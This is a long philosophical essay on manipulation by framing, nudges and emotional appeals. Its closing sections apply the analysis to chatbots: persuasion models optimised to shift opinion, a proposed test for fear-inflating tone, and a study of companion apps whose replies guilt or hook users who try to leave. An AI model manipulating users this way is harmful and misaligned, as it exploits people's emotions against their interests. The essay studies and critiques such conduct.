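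If Levy is right, a surgeon who says "90% survive" may be recommending the operation as well as indicating that it is better than usual. The surgeon in SURGERY, who always says "survive", does recommend the operation, so patients who hear the word as a recommendation are right about that. But a surgeon will usually have said openly that the operation is the best choice, and patients who then treat "survive" as further support are counting the same recommendation twice.

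Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, is sympathetic to Levy's conclusion but thinks the argument needs more detail. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy would say that the advertisement makes a reasoning process misfire, just as voters' reasoning does when they favour whoever comes first on a randomly ordered ballot. Parmer replies that we can't tell a misfire from normal operation until we know how the process works.

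On Parmer's own account, nudges trigger dispositions to decide by rules of thumb, such as taking the first option that is good enough. Many of these rules are good, and people can set them aside when they see a better way to decide, so a nudged person can reason well. Parmer thinks this creates a danger, because a nudge's designer can use people's good reasoning to steer them towards the designer's ends. The surgeon who always says "survive" steers patients by relying on their reasonable assumptions about how surgeons talk.

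### Keeling's objection and Levy's reply

Levy had earlier defended a narrower class of nudges, "nudges to reason", which make people more receptive to good evidence. For example, people are more likely to accept evidence against their political views if it comes from someone on their own side, so policymakers could have such a person present it. Levy argued that these nudges do not bypass people's ability to deliberate, because the processes they use are part of that ability.

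Keeling (2017), in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, objects that someone can fail to respect people as reasoners without bypassing their reasoning. Suppose only two pieces of evidence bear on a choice. Either alone would give you overriding reason to choose A, but together they would give you decisive reason to choose B. If someone deliberately tells you only one, you will reason correctly and choose A. In Keeling's view, that person has deceived you.

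This structure seems less strange if you imagine an island that you can reach by either of two bridges or by ferry, where driving is normally quicker. If you learn only that one bridge is closed, you should drive over the other. But if you learn that both are closed, you should take the ferry. So when both are closed, someone who wants you to miss the ferry only has to tell you about one closure.

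Keeling also imagines a law that makes a newspaper publish some arguments for policies its readers oppose, to make those readers more receptive to other sources. He thinks the law fails to treat them as people who chose their newspaper for good reasons. He argues that they deserve to be treated that way even if many of them didn't.

In *Nudges to reason*, Levy replies that people can deceive with any method of changing minds, including rational argument, so the possibility of deception is not a special problem for nudges. He does not think the newspaper law is disrespectful as long as the government doesn't hide it, because readers can decide whether to read the articles.

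Levy seems right about the newspaper, and his point about deception is a good answer to people who think nudges are inherently worse than arguments. But his point also means that a nudge can give someone a reason and still be manipulative. The person who mentions one closed bridge, for example, has given you a good reason not to use it.

### From nudges to brain interventions

Douglas, in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, questions whether nudges usually communicate recommendations. He distinguishes between perceiving a recommendation and recognising one. Suppose that whenever a woman finds a receipt on the pavement, she assumes someone dropped it there to recommend the shop. Occasionally someone has, but even then she doesn't recognise the recommendation, because she would have perceived one even if nobody had intended it.

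Douglas thinks this may also be true of people who choose the food at eye level in a cafeteria. To recognise a recommendation, they would have to be sensitive to whether the staff put the food there because they thought customers should eat it. In an experiment by Kroese and colleagues, only three of 91 people identified a nudge of this kind. The nudge worked equally well whether or not the researchers disclosed their purpose, which suggests that people respond to the position of the food and not to the intention behind it.

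Levy's argument works better for words than for shelves, because the dice experiment shows that speakers' descriptions do depend on the facts. A patient who attends to such differences is unlike the woman who finds receipts. However, the patient cannot tell a surgeon who chooses words informatively from one who always says "survive". The patient takes the second surgeon's wording as a sign that the operation is unusually good, whether or not it is.

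Levy could fall back on a weaker claim, that a nudge gives someone a reason if it expresses that the person has a reason and the person's response is sensitive to whether this is true. Douglas thinks this is the most promising version of the defence, but that it would also count interventions that don't give reasons. He imagines a prison cafeteria so cool that prisoners drink too little. The staff spray the air with a hormone that makes people thirsty. They tell the prisoners what they are doing and why, but the prisoners have nowhere else to eat. Suppose the spray works best on the most dehydrated prisoners, who also have the most reason to drink. The spray then seems to meet both conditions. The staff use it because they think the prisoners have reason to drink, and the prisoners' response depends on how much reason they have.

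Yet it is hard to believe that spraying people with a hormone treats them as rational agents. The comparison holds even though the spray works through the body, since speech also works by making the listener's eardrums vibrate. Douglas thinks that defenders of nudges must either explain how the spray differs from the nudges they approve of or accept that drugging people without their consent can sometimes treat them as rational. He does not conclude that the spray is acceptable, but he also challenges people who object to such drugs to explain what is wrong with it if it gives prisoners a reason.

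One possible difference is that a listener can question a speaker. If a surgeon says "90% survive", the patient can ask whether that is unusually good, and the surgeon then has to answer honestly or lie. People can't question a feeling of thirst or the arrangement of a cafeteria shelf in this way, so the difference would help defend some frames but not nudges in general.

### Unavoidable frames

People who defend deliberate framing often say that some frame is unavoidable. A surgeon who tells a patient the odds has to put them in some form, and a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. Since the patient will hear the odds in some frame anyway, they argue, it isn't manipulative to choose the one that leads to the better decision.

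The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies with an example in which Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway carriage so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Jones would have bumped into him anyway, but that doesn't excuse what he did. Similarly, people can't escape all non-rational influence, but that does not by itself justify using it on them deliberately.

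The story refutes the argument that whatever is unavoidable must be innocent. It does not show that deliberate framing is wrong, because Jones harms his rival, while the surgeon may be helping the patient. Jones can also behave well more easily, since he only has to avoid pushing people, but a surgeon who has read about framing effects cannot forget them and must still say something.

The surgeon can avoid choosing a frame for its power to produce consent by following the wording of the hospital's leaflet or tossing a coin, though neither method is perfect. In the worked example, a coin toss would make half the patients raise their estimate to 0.67 and the other half lower it to 0.25, when it should stay at 0.5 for all of them. The surgeon would not be aiming at either mistake, so on most accounts this would not be manipulation, but patients would be no better informed. A surgeon who cares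 about informing patients would do better to choose the word that gives the particular patient an accurate picture or, better still, to say explicitly what the word only implies, as in "90% survive, which is about average for this operation."

### Giving both frames

An obvious remedy is to give both frames. For example, a surgeon could say, "Out of 100 patients, 90 survive and 10 die." The patient then doesn't have to wonder why the surgeon mentioned only survival. This is an improvement, although, as the encyclopedia entry points out, one of the two frames must still come first. The patient may take a hint from the order, but probably a weaker one.

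Seeing both frames may not free the patient from the framing effect. The people who answered both versions of the disease problem did not settle on a single preference, and each version continued to influence them. Kahneman and Tversky nevertheless recommend framing a decision in more than one way to test how stable one's preference is. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) are similarly hopeful that people can always reframe an issue for themselves or others.

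If a patient wants the operation under both descriptions, neither the patient nor the surgeon needs to worry much about the wording. If the patient wants it under only one, the test reveals a conflict but does not resolve it, and there may be no earlier, undistorted preference to recover. The patient might have to think about what survival would make possible, how bad the alternative is and how much risk is acceptable. The surgeon can help with this without picking one description over the other. On Klenk's account, someone who gives both frames to reveal the odds is not a manipulator, even if the patient remains undecided.

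### Frames that stress different facts

Many frames are not equivalent. Druckman (2001), in *Implications of Framing Effects*, quotes a definition of frames as principles of "selection, emphasis, and presentation". For example, a speaker can say that a medicine relieves pain without mentioning that it damages the liver.

Such frames therefore more clearly give people reasons than equivalent frames do, but they can also mislead people more seriously. The patient who hears about the pain relief learns a real reason to take the medicine. But a speaker who hides the liver damage leaves out a reason against it, just as someone who mentions only one bridge leaves out what would make you take the ferry. Even purely informative nudges can raise this problem. The encyclopedia entry notes that nutrition labels might lead people to choose food for health rather than taste simply because the labels are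 about health.

The choice of which risks to mention also leaks information. If a surgeon warns a patient about a scar and some nausea, the patient will reasonably infer that there is nothing much worse to warn about, since surgeons normally mention the most serious risks first. A surgeon who knows that the patient could lose her voice but mentions only the scar and the nausea exploits that inference without saying anything false. On a trickery account, this is clearly manipulation if the surgeon wants the patient to underestimate the danger.

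Health campaigns can stress either the advantages of wearing a seat belt or the disadvantages of not wearing one. In their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie say it is still an open question whether the choice between such messages conveys information. They write that people are usually more likely to act when the message stresses the disadvantages of not acting. "A seat belt could save your life" and "without a seat belt you could die" may describe the same benefit, but they may also make people think of different things.

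The adviser in CLINIC can mislead by emphasis even after giving all the figures. If the adviser says that one patient in twenty recovered and then talks for ten minutes about that patient, the listener may infer that the recovery is more relevant to her own case than the nineteen failures. The inference would be reasonable if the patient who recovered was her age and had her form of the disease. If the adviser has no such reason to dwell on that patient, the emphasis is a false signal, much like the word "survive" from the surgeon who always uses it.

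FAMINE also involves selection, because a speaker who describes starving children in detail will probably spend less time on the cost of helping them or the needs of people elsewhere. No speaker can cover everything relevant, so a listener who demanded a complete account would never hear an appeal. A speaker can give two equivalent frames in one sentence, but when the facts differ, the speaker has to decide which ones matter enough to mention, and the listener may care about others.

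## Whose standards decide that an emotion fits

A speaker and a listener can also agree on all the facts but disagree about how to feel about them. Suppose that in GUILT, Y is taking a job abroad while Tonya's parents are old but in good health. Irving believes it would be seriously wrong to leave them, and he tries to make her feel guilty. Tonya thinks it would be all right. If manipulation means trying to give someone an unfitting emotion, Irving is manipulating her by her standards but not by his own. If there is a correct answer that depends on neither of them, we would have to know it before we could say whether he is manipulating her.

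Noggle set out these three options in 1996. He pointed out that reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, or for hope or worry. He doubted that anyone could work out an objective standard, and chose the influencer's. Philosophers still disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Claudia Mills also used the influencer's view of what counts as a bad reason, Jason Hanna prefers objective standards, and Anne Barnhill thinks people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently.

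### Objective standards

Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, discusses Hanna's example of a sincere cult leader. The leader recruits followers with tactics that seem manipulative but stop short of coercion, and believes these tactics help recruits see the truth and decide wisely. If only the leader's own standards counted, this would not be manipulation. Hanna thinks sincerity is not enough to clear the leader, and that we should ask whether the tactics actually make recruits deliberate worse.

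Dunstan objects that objective standards would count too many honest people as manipulators. Physicians once taught their apprentices that health depends on a balance of four humours. They had good reason to believe this, but it was false, so if manipulation meant giving people beliefs that are in fact faulty, they would have been manipulating their apprentices. Since religions contradict one another, at least some sincere preachers would also be manipulating their congregations.

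This objection is weaker against Hanna than against a cruder view. Hanna was concerned with non-rational means that make deliberation worse, which would not include a physician's arguments. They might include a preacher's terrifying descriptions of hell, if there is no hell. A believer and an atheist could then disagree about whether the preacher was manipulating anyone, even if they agreed about everything he said and intended. That is awkward for anyone who hoped to identify manipulation without first settling what is true, but it is not absurd, because people do argue about manipulation this way.

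### The target's own standards

The target's own standards can suit a manipulator very well, though they seem the natural ones to use because the emotion and the decision are hers. A woman whose husband has convinced her over many years that she deserves contempt may think shame is the right response to burning the dinner. When he makes her ashamed of it, her shame fits by her own standards.

In a less painful case from Noggle, two people are competing for the affection of a third, and one of them, a noted chemist, has an annoying habit of thinking aloud about work over dinner. The rival mentions a new finding in the chemist's field, knowing the chemist will start thinking aloud about it. The chemist may be grateful for the news, which is worth attending to by the chemist's own standards. But the rival meant it to distract the chemist from what mattered at that dinner, and Noggle counts this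 as manipulation. Dunstan adds that a lie need not leave people worse off by their own standards. If the target already believes what the liar says, the lie changes nothing, but the liar has still tried to deceive.

One could instead appeal to what the target would think on reflection. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) quotes the political scientist James Fishkin, who holds that a message manipulates a person if its purpose is to change her views in a way she would not accept if she thought about it under good conditions. The ashamed wife might well reject her shame after some time away from her husband. But this test depends on which conditions count as good. Some people will keep their bad standards even with time, quiet and correct information. Requiring good judgement as well would make the test an objective standard.

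### The influencer's standards

Noggle gave two arguments for going by the influencer's standards. The first is that lying also depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not a liar. The second is that lying is, in his view, a form of manipulation. If we judged manipulation by some other standard, people could lie without manipulating anyone, or manipulate someone by saying what they themselves believed to be true and relevant. Having applied the influencer's standards to beliefs, he thought it natural to apply them to emotions too.

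Noggle's second argument is that influencers may not know what the target regards as the right response, and may be wrong about what the right response is. If either of those standards decided what counts as manipulation, people would often manipulate others without knowing it. Noggle thought it makes little sense to prohibit something if people cannot tell when they are doing it. If the influencer's own standards count, the influencer is at least in a position to know.

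Both arguments assume that influencers have a view about how the target should feel. People usually know whether they believe what they are saying, but someone who chooses a frightening picture may never have considered how frightened people should be. Dunstan describes a similar case involving belief. A busy waiter tells a customer that the vegetable soup is vegan, without knowing or caring whether it is, and it turns out to contain butter. Dunstan does not call this a lie, but widens Noggle's definition to cover influencers who do not try to avoid leaving the target in a faulty state.

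The faulty state is still one that falls short by the influencer's own standards. This works for the waiter, who would presumably agree that beliefs about soup should be true. It works less well for the person who chose the picture, because if she has no view about the right amount of fear, she has no standard for the audience to fall short of. The waiter's case also suggests an answer to Noggle's second argument. He can't learn what is in the soup by examining his own intentions, but we can still expect him to find out. We could likewise expect people to find out something about those they try to influence.

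Noggle later noticed a further problem, using the example of a campaign advertisement that dozens of people work on. It is unclear whether we should go by what all of them think, what most of them think, or what the person with the final say thinks. In WARNING, a doctor might think that smokers should be far more afraid, the designer might find the picture excessive, and the official who approves it might care only about how many people quit. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, makes the related point that standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, but there is often none when algorithms select what people see on social media.

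This standard gives even a single, conscientious influencer little guidance. A surgeon who wonders how frightened a patient should be learns only that he should not make her more frightened than he thinks right. Noggle could reply that a definition of lying does not tell people what is true either. That is a fair defence of the definition, but a surgeon who wants to avoid misleading his patient still needs another standard, and will probably have to learn something about her to find it.

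### The sincere racist

Noggle accepted an uncomfortable consequence of his view, that a racist who tries to make his neighbours afraid of a family from another ethnic group is not manipulating them if he sincerely thinks they ought to be afraid. He is trying to bring their feelings closer to what he regards as right. Someone who stirred up the same fear without believing it was right, perhaps to win an election, would be manipulating them.

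Noggle did not mean this as an excuse. He thought that holding racist beliefs can be highly immoral, and that the sincere racist might be the worse of the two. He likewise considered children selfish, but not manipulative, when they sulk because they sincerely believe their wishes matter more than other people's. The distinction has some practical use, since one can try to show a sincere racist that he is wrong, while the other man already knows that his claims are false.

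The neighbours have less reason to care whether the speaker meant what he said, because their fear is equally groundless either way. His beliefs matter for judging what kind of wrong he did, but they don't help the neighbours decide whether to trust their fear.

It can also be hard to tell the two men apart, because a man who is pretending has every reason to say he is sincere. Dunstan suggests looking for evidence of motives in how people behave and what they stand to gain. One example is a television preacher who has warned for ten years that the world is about to end while selling emergency rations to her viewers. Her profits are a reason to suspect that she is insincere, though they do not prove it.

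Some sincere people are manipulators even by their own standards. Dunstan replies to Hanna that typical cult tactics are dishonest in themselves. In love bombing, for example, members show a newcomer exaggerated affection to win trust quickly. The leader may sincerely believe that recruits will end up seeing the truth, but he knows the affection is exaggerated, so he knowingly gives them a false belief along the way. The racist would do the same if he illustrated his speech with a crime he knew was atypical.

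This answer covers many real cults, but not a leader who truly loves every newcomer. Dunstan would say genuine affection is not love bombing, which seems right. But Hanna could reply that a week of overwhelming affection may cloud a recruit's judgement whether or not it is genuine.

### Sharing the emotion

Keith Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion forbid appeals to emotions the persuader does not share. According to Noggle, they also require that the same thing arouse the emotion in both persuader and audience. Noggle gives the example of a politician who fears immigration because immigrants may become citizens and support the opposing party. If the politician makes voters afraid that immigrants are criminals, the politician and the voters both fear immigration but for different reasons, so the politician violates this requirement.

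A racist who tells his neighbours what really frightens him satisfies this condition. But Dowding also requires persuaders to aim to learn the truth or reach agreement together with the people they address, and to be willing to change their own minds. A racist who would never reconsider fails that requirement, but he may still not be a manipulator, because the conditions are meant only to be sufficient for persuasion to be non-manipulative. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, propose conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, which they call Suitable Reason and Testimonial Honesty.

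The requirement that speakers share the emotions they appeal to suits public debate better than private advice. Voters and politicians often face the same dangers, so we can reasonably expect a politician to feel the fear he spreads. But a surgeon does not face the danger he describes to a patient, just as an anti-smoking campaigner who has never smoked does not face the danger he describes. Even if the surgeon did face it, he might not mind it as much as the patient does.

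Dunstan argues that we can consistently think an emotion appropriate for someone else but not for ourselves, and applies this to an example of Barnhill's. An adviser believes that re-election would be good for the president but that he is not trying hard enough. The president went to Yale and feels intense malice towards Princeton graduates, so she reminds him that his opponent is one. Barnhill does not think this is manipulation, which fits her view that manipulation typically works against the target's self-interest. Dunstan suggests instead that the adviser may find the rivalry childish but still think it appropriate for the president.

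This is plausible only up to a point. Hating Princeton graduates may be typical of the president, but his opponent doesn't deserve to be hated for going there. An emotion that suits a person because of what he values is different from one he is merely prone to.

### One warning for two patients

Imagine an operation that raises life expectancy from six years to eight. Three in ten patients who have it need full-time care for the rest of their lives, though this does not make them die sooner. Those who refuse it can look after themselves until they die. A surgeon gives these figures to two patients, Clara and Nora, and describes in frightening detail what it is like to need help with washing, dressing and eating. They become equally afraid, and both refuse the operation.

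Clara most wants a long life, and would accept full-time care to get one. For her, the operation offers eight years instead of six. Nora most wants independence, and places no value on years spent in full-time care. She can expect 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 years of independence with the operation and six without it. So the same warning leads Nora to the choice that better serves what she cares about, but leads Clara to give up two years of life. Few people care about only one thing, but many differ in how much they value a long life and independence.

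Under an objective standard, the right amount of fear could still differ between Clara and Nora. The right shoe size is objective, but it depends on the foot. Similarly, the right amount of fear may depend on how much a person cares about what she could lose. If so, the surgeon has to know what each patient values. If the right amount were the same for everyone, he would not need to know this, but he would have to decide for both of them how much independence is worth.

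If the patients' own standards count, the surgeon has to find out what those are. This may be difficult once he has frightened the patients, because Clara may then say that her fear is entirely reasonable.

Noggle's account requires the surgeon to have a belief about the patient, but the belief doesn't have to be true. A surgeon who assumes that everyone dreads dependence more than death manipulates neither patient, though he is wrong about Clara. If he knows what Clara wants and frightens her anyway because he would rather not operate, he manipulates her. He could still give Nora the same warning in good faith.

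Dowding's condition requires the surgeon to know his own feelings. A surgeon who is terrified of dependence could meet it while passing his terror on to both patients, even though it suits only Nora. If he would not mind needing care himself, he would fail it by frightening Nora, who has more to fear than he does.

On Barnhill's definition, the surgeon needs to know what is in a patient's interest. If this means getting what she most wants, refusing is against Clara's interest but not Nora's. If it means living as long as possible, refusing is against Nora's interest too, although he would be manipulating her only if her fear also fell short of an ideal. The surgeon could learn from experience what is typically bad for patients, but he would still not know how Clara differs from Nora.

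### Revealing reasons to a stranger

Klenk's test is whether the surgeon chose the frightening description in order to reveal reasons to Clara. Klenk does not judge an influence by its outcome, so her two lost years do not by themselves count against the surgeon. But the prospect of dependence is a much weaker reason against the operation for Clara than for Nora, and it is not obvious that the surgeon can aim to reveal a patient's reasons without knowing what she values.

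There is a good case that a surgeon can avoid manipulating patients without knowing their values. A librarian can arrange the shelves to help readers find what they want without knowing what any of them wants. The surgeon can say how long patients live and how many need care, and leave each patient to decide how much this matters. Klenk's marketer, who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a medicine, need not care about the goals of everyone who passes it. If avoiding manipulation required knowing each person's values, putting up an honest warning sign for strangers would count as manipulation.

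On the other hand, a frightening description leaves the patient less free than a figure does to decide what matters. A frightened person already feels that the danger is important. If the surgeon describes dependence vividly and mentions the two extra years in a single sentence, he encourages Clara to give dependence more weight. He can hardly claim to be showing her how much weight she has reason to give it if he has no idea what she wants. Klenk himself says that the norms for influencing someone depend on that person's attributes.

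These arguments apply to different means of influence. A surgeon who only gives the figures needs to know very little about the patient. If he also wants to frighten her, he needs to know enough to judge whether fear will help her see what matters to her. He can ask her. If Clara says she would put up with almost anything to see her grandchildren grow up, he can describe the two extra years as vividly as the risk of dependence. The campaigners in WARNING cannot ask every smoker, but they can safely assume that nearly all of them want to avoid lung disease. They would have less excuse for frightening people about something many of their audience do not mind.

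A speaker who knows what someone values may still fail to reveal reasons to them. In one of Klenk's examples, Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden. There are, by stipulation, good reasons to do so, but Bart's views about whom to trust keep him from taking them in. Bart loves donkeys and thinks that anyone associated with them should hold office, so Kelly appeals to this, since the donkey is the symbol of Biden's party. Klenk is unsure whether Kelly manipulates Bart. By Klenk's criterion Kelly seems to, because he knows what will move Bart and chooses it for that purpose, though it has no bearing on whether Biden would be a good president.

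A surgeon who would rather not operate could use his patients' answers in the same way. Once Nora had told him how much she values her independence, he would know to frighten her with the prospect of losing it. He could tell Clara about the few patients who die during the operation.

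## Chatbots that adapt their tone to the user

A surgeon has to ask Clara and Nora what they value, but a chatbot may have months of a user's messages to draw on. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells them, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." This resembles GUILT, but in GUILT we can ask what Irving believes about Y and why he wants Tonya to feel guilty. It is unclear whether the assistant believes or wants anything, and perhaps nobody at the company that sells it thought of that sentence.

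### Where the tone comes from

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge amount of human writing, which includes comfort, flattery, threats and sermons. Developers then adjust how it responds. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, note that people increasingly call this "character training" when it concerns the style of the replies. Developers can train the model on examples in the style they want, or ask people to compare replies and train it to produce the kind that people prefer. If people prefer sympathetic replies, the model becomes more sympathetic, whether they liked the sympathy because it helped them understand something or because it was pleasant.

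A company can also change a chatbot's tone without retraining the model, by adding an instruction that users don't see, such as "be warm" or "keep the conversation going." If the software stores notes about each user and includes them with every new message, the model may write gently to someone who mentioned a bereavement last month.

Developers can also select a chatbot's replies directly for their effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations in which a chatbot had tried to change people's political opinions to train a second model. This model predicted how far a reply would move someone's opinion. In later conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and participants saw the one with the highest prediction. The second model gave higher scores to replies that resembled those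 that had worked before, and it had no instructions to favour frightening, comforting or factual ones.

### Manipulation without intention

On Noggle's original account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on how the influencer thinks the target ought to feel. The second model in that experiment predicts changes of opinion and has no view about how anyone ought to feel. The researchers did not write the replies and could not have had a view about each of them. The problem is worse here than with the campaign advertisement that dozens of people worked on, because at least one of those people wrote the words. The accounts of Susser and colleagues and of Renzo face the same difficulty, because they also require an intention.

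Klenk gives the example of very simple website software that shows visitors different versions of a page and automatically keeps the one that sells the most. The winning version may contain a deceptive trick that the site's owner never asked for. Klenk thinks the owner can still be acting manipulatively, because the owner was indifferent to how the page would influence people. The trickery account cannot easily explain this if the owner never meant to trick anyone. Klenk sees a wider gap where the manipulation seems to come from the system itself rather than from a person using it.

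The Mistake Account seems less vulnerable to this objection, since it defines manipulation by how an influence works. If the health assistant makes someone more ashamed than a meal warrants, it has introduced a mistake, whether or not anybody meant it to. But a misprinted bus timetable also introduces mistakes, and it doesn't manipulate anyone. The account has to exclude accidents, and with software it may not be possible to do this by appealing to intention.

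Klenk appeals to function instead. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a post from his series for Cardiff University, he says that YouTube's recommender system metaphorically "wants" people to spend more time on the site. The metaphor is apt because the system optimises for engagement, so its influence on viewers is no accident even if nobody intended a particular recommendation. Klenk thinks that revealing reasons is not part of the system's function. It may offer someone an extremist video regardless of whether they have any reason to watch it.

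Klenk also argues from the victim's side that if Iago in *Othello* turned out to be a cyborg, Othello's jealousy would be no less manipulated. That seems right, but a cyborg that lies and schemes exactly as Iago does may have intentions too, so we can learn less from the example about software that only ranks possible replies.

*From knowing too little to knowing too much* (Farina, 2026) extends this idea to software that recognises emotions. Farina argues that because emotions influence how people deliberate, systems that can manipulate emotions can interfere with deliberation and so restrict autonomy. At present these systems often misread emotions, which makes it hard for them to detect whether an attempt to change someone's feelings has worked, but Farina argues that solving this problem would create a worse one.

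Changing someone's emotions does not always interfere with their deliberation, so we can't assume that it undermines their autonomy. On one view that Farina discusses, emotions make our values more salient to us. If so, a chatbot that calmed an angry user might help her see what she cares about. Farina accepts that some people would want software to help them control a dangerous rage. So we need to distinguish influence on emotions that helps people deliberate from influence that doesn't.

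### Too much manipulation

Klenk's functional reading could make everything a language model writes count as manipulative. If the model's only function is to predict the next word, then the purpose of revealing reasons never explains what it writes, and it manipulates even a user who asks for the boiling point of water. Klenk recognises the risk that generative AI will turn out to be "necessarily manipulative", and says this would be unhelpful because it would blur the boundary between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

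One way to avoid this result is to consider what developers selected the replies for. Heart cells only contract, but the heart's function is to pump blood. Similarly, a chatbot works by predicting words, but its function may depend on what its developers rewarded. Revealing reasons is part of that function if they rewarded accurate answers that users could later explain in their own words, but not if they rewarded long conversations.

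Training on human approval falls somewhere between these, since people approve of both clear explanations and flattery. The same chatbot might therefore be manipulative in some replies and not in others. This view is more plausible than condemning all of its replies, but it means that people often can't tell whether a reply is manipulative without knowing how the company trained the model, which few outsiders know.

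### Tone that helps people understand

Suppose a frightened user asks a chatbot to explain a biopsy result. The chatbot uses gentle words and gives her one figure at a time, because she will take in more that way. Another chatbot might write the same reply because users who feel soothed are more likely to renew their subscriptions.

The two chatbots behave differently when comforting the user conflicts with helping her understand. If the result is bad, a chatbot that adapts its tone to help her understand will still tell her so, as gently as it can, while one that does so to increase subscriptions may leave out the worst of it or make it sound better than it is. One could check this by asking users afterwards what they believe their result means. If the gentle version leaves them calmer but wrong about the odds, the tone has not helped them understand.

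A health service may use a chatbot to encourage patients to take their medicine, and wanting that outcome is not in itself a problem. The chatbot can show patients how dangerous their condition is, or it can frighten them as much as it takes to make them take the medicine. To tell these apart, we can ask whether the chatbot would give milder warnings if the condition were less dangerous but the goal stayed the same.

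### The changed-risk test

Suppose a clinic instructs a chatbot to get patients to come in for a scan. The chatbot is told, correctly, that 10% of them will have a stroke that the scan would have prevented, and it describes strokes in frightening language. If the true risk were 0.1% and the chatbot were told this, but everything else stayed the same, would its language be less frightening?

Chatbots word their replies differently each time, so a test would need many conversations at each level of risk. People who did not know the risk level could then read the replies with the figures removed and rate how frightening they were from 0 to 100. The chatbot would pass if, for example, the average rating fell from 70 at the higher risk to 25 at the lower one, but not if it fell only to 68. The language need not become milder in proportion to the drop in risk.

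Klenk's comparison sets a reply against what an influencer aiming to reveal reasons would have said, so someone has to work out the ideal reply. The changed-risk test avoids this by keeping the aim the same and changing the reasons. It resembles the fear-appeal experiments that varied whether the remedy works, but it examines the speaker's response rather than the audience's.

It would also help to hold the risk at 10% and change the goal. Suppose the clinic is full and tells the chatbot to discourage scans. If the chatbot's language then becomes soothing, it is adjusting its tone to suit the clinic's interests.

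Failing the test is strong evidence of manipulation on Klenk's account. If the chatbot is equally alarming whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%, the size of the risk doesn't explain the alarm, and the goal of filling appointments probably does. Passing is weaker evidence against manipulation. A chatbot trained only to produce bookings might become calmer at 0.1% because patients tend to lose trust and leave when they see a terrifying description next to a tiny figure. It would then be like the politician who gives good arguments only because voters respond to them.

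The Mistake Account also requires us to look at the patients. If both groups end up equally afraid, at least one is making a mistake, as with the two leaflets about operations. But passing the test doesn't show that either group's fear is right, since a fall from 95 to 80 might leave everyone too frightened. Noggle's original account still requires an intention, which the test could help establish. Developers who see their chatbot fail and release it anyway can no longer claim they didn't know it was frightening people too much.

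For the strict version of the bypassing account, the result makes no difference, because patients deliberate either way. It matters more if bypassing means using something other than a reason. Patients can reasonably take an alarmed tone as a sign of danger if the tone varies with the risk, but a tone that never varies gives them no information, just as the word "survive" gives none when a surgeon always uses it. On the hidden influence account, the failure matters only if patients are unaware of it. A notice that reads "This assistant sounds worried about everything" might be enough to keep the tone from being manipulative, even if patients still found the messages frightening.

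The test is of little use under the pressure account, since describing a danger does not add a penalty for refusing. The account would apply if the chatbot told patients that their staying at home would hurt it, but changing the risk of a stroke would not show whether that was manipulative.

A chatbot can also fail for innocent reasons, such as the clinic fixing the wording in advance or the software not passing on the risk figure. A stroke is equally terrible whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, so people who doubt there is a right amount of fear may think both versions should include some frightening detail. They would have more trouble defending a chatbot that made a stroke sound imminent when the risk was 0.1%.

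### Companion apps that don't want users to leave

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more the longer people use them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these chatbots write when a user says goodbye. They tested six apps 200 times each. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now."

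In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used at least one tactic that the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. The proportion ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. About a third of these replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the farewell, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation. None of its replies used any of these tactics.

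Two of the researchers decided which replies were manipulative, and their categories are broad. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. The audit also can't show why the apps produce these replies. Developers may have rewarded long conversations, or the models may be imitating clingy characters from fiction. The difference matters on Klenk's reading, though a company that noticed the pattern and kept it because it was profitable would have given it a function. The results for Flourish show that a companion app can let people leave without these replies.

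De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. Those who received the neutral goodbye stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. Those who received "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who received the plea "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages.

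Guilt did not explain any of these effects. People who were told there was one more thing stayed out of curiosity, and some of the other replies made people angry enough to answer back. In 250 conversations where people had kept writing, the researchers found that three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. The participants had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. In a further experiment, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, but that reply does not rely on guilt.

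Several accounts of manipulation apply to the plea. If the chatbot has no needs, it presents a false reason for guilt, so anyone who felt guilty was mistaken. People who stayed only to avoid being rude were responding to a kind of pressure. The promise of one more thing is harder to classify. Curiosity is reasonable if the chatbot has something interesting to add, but it withheld what might have been a reason to stay when it could have just said it.

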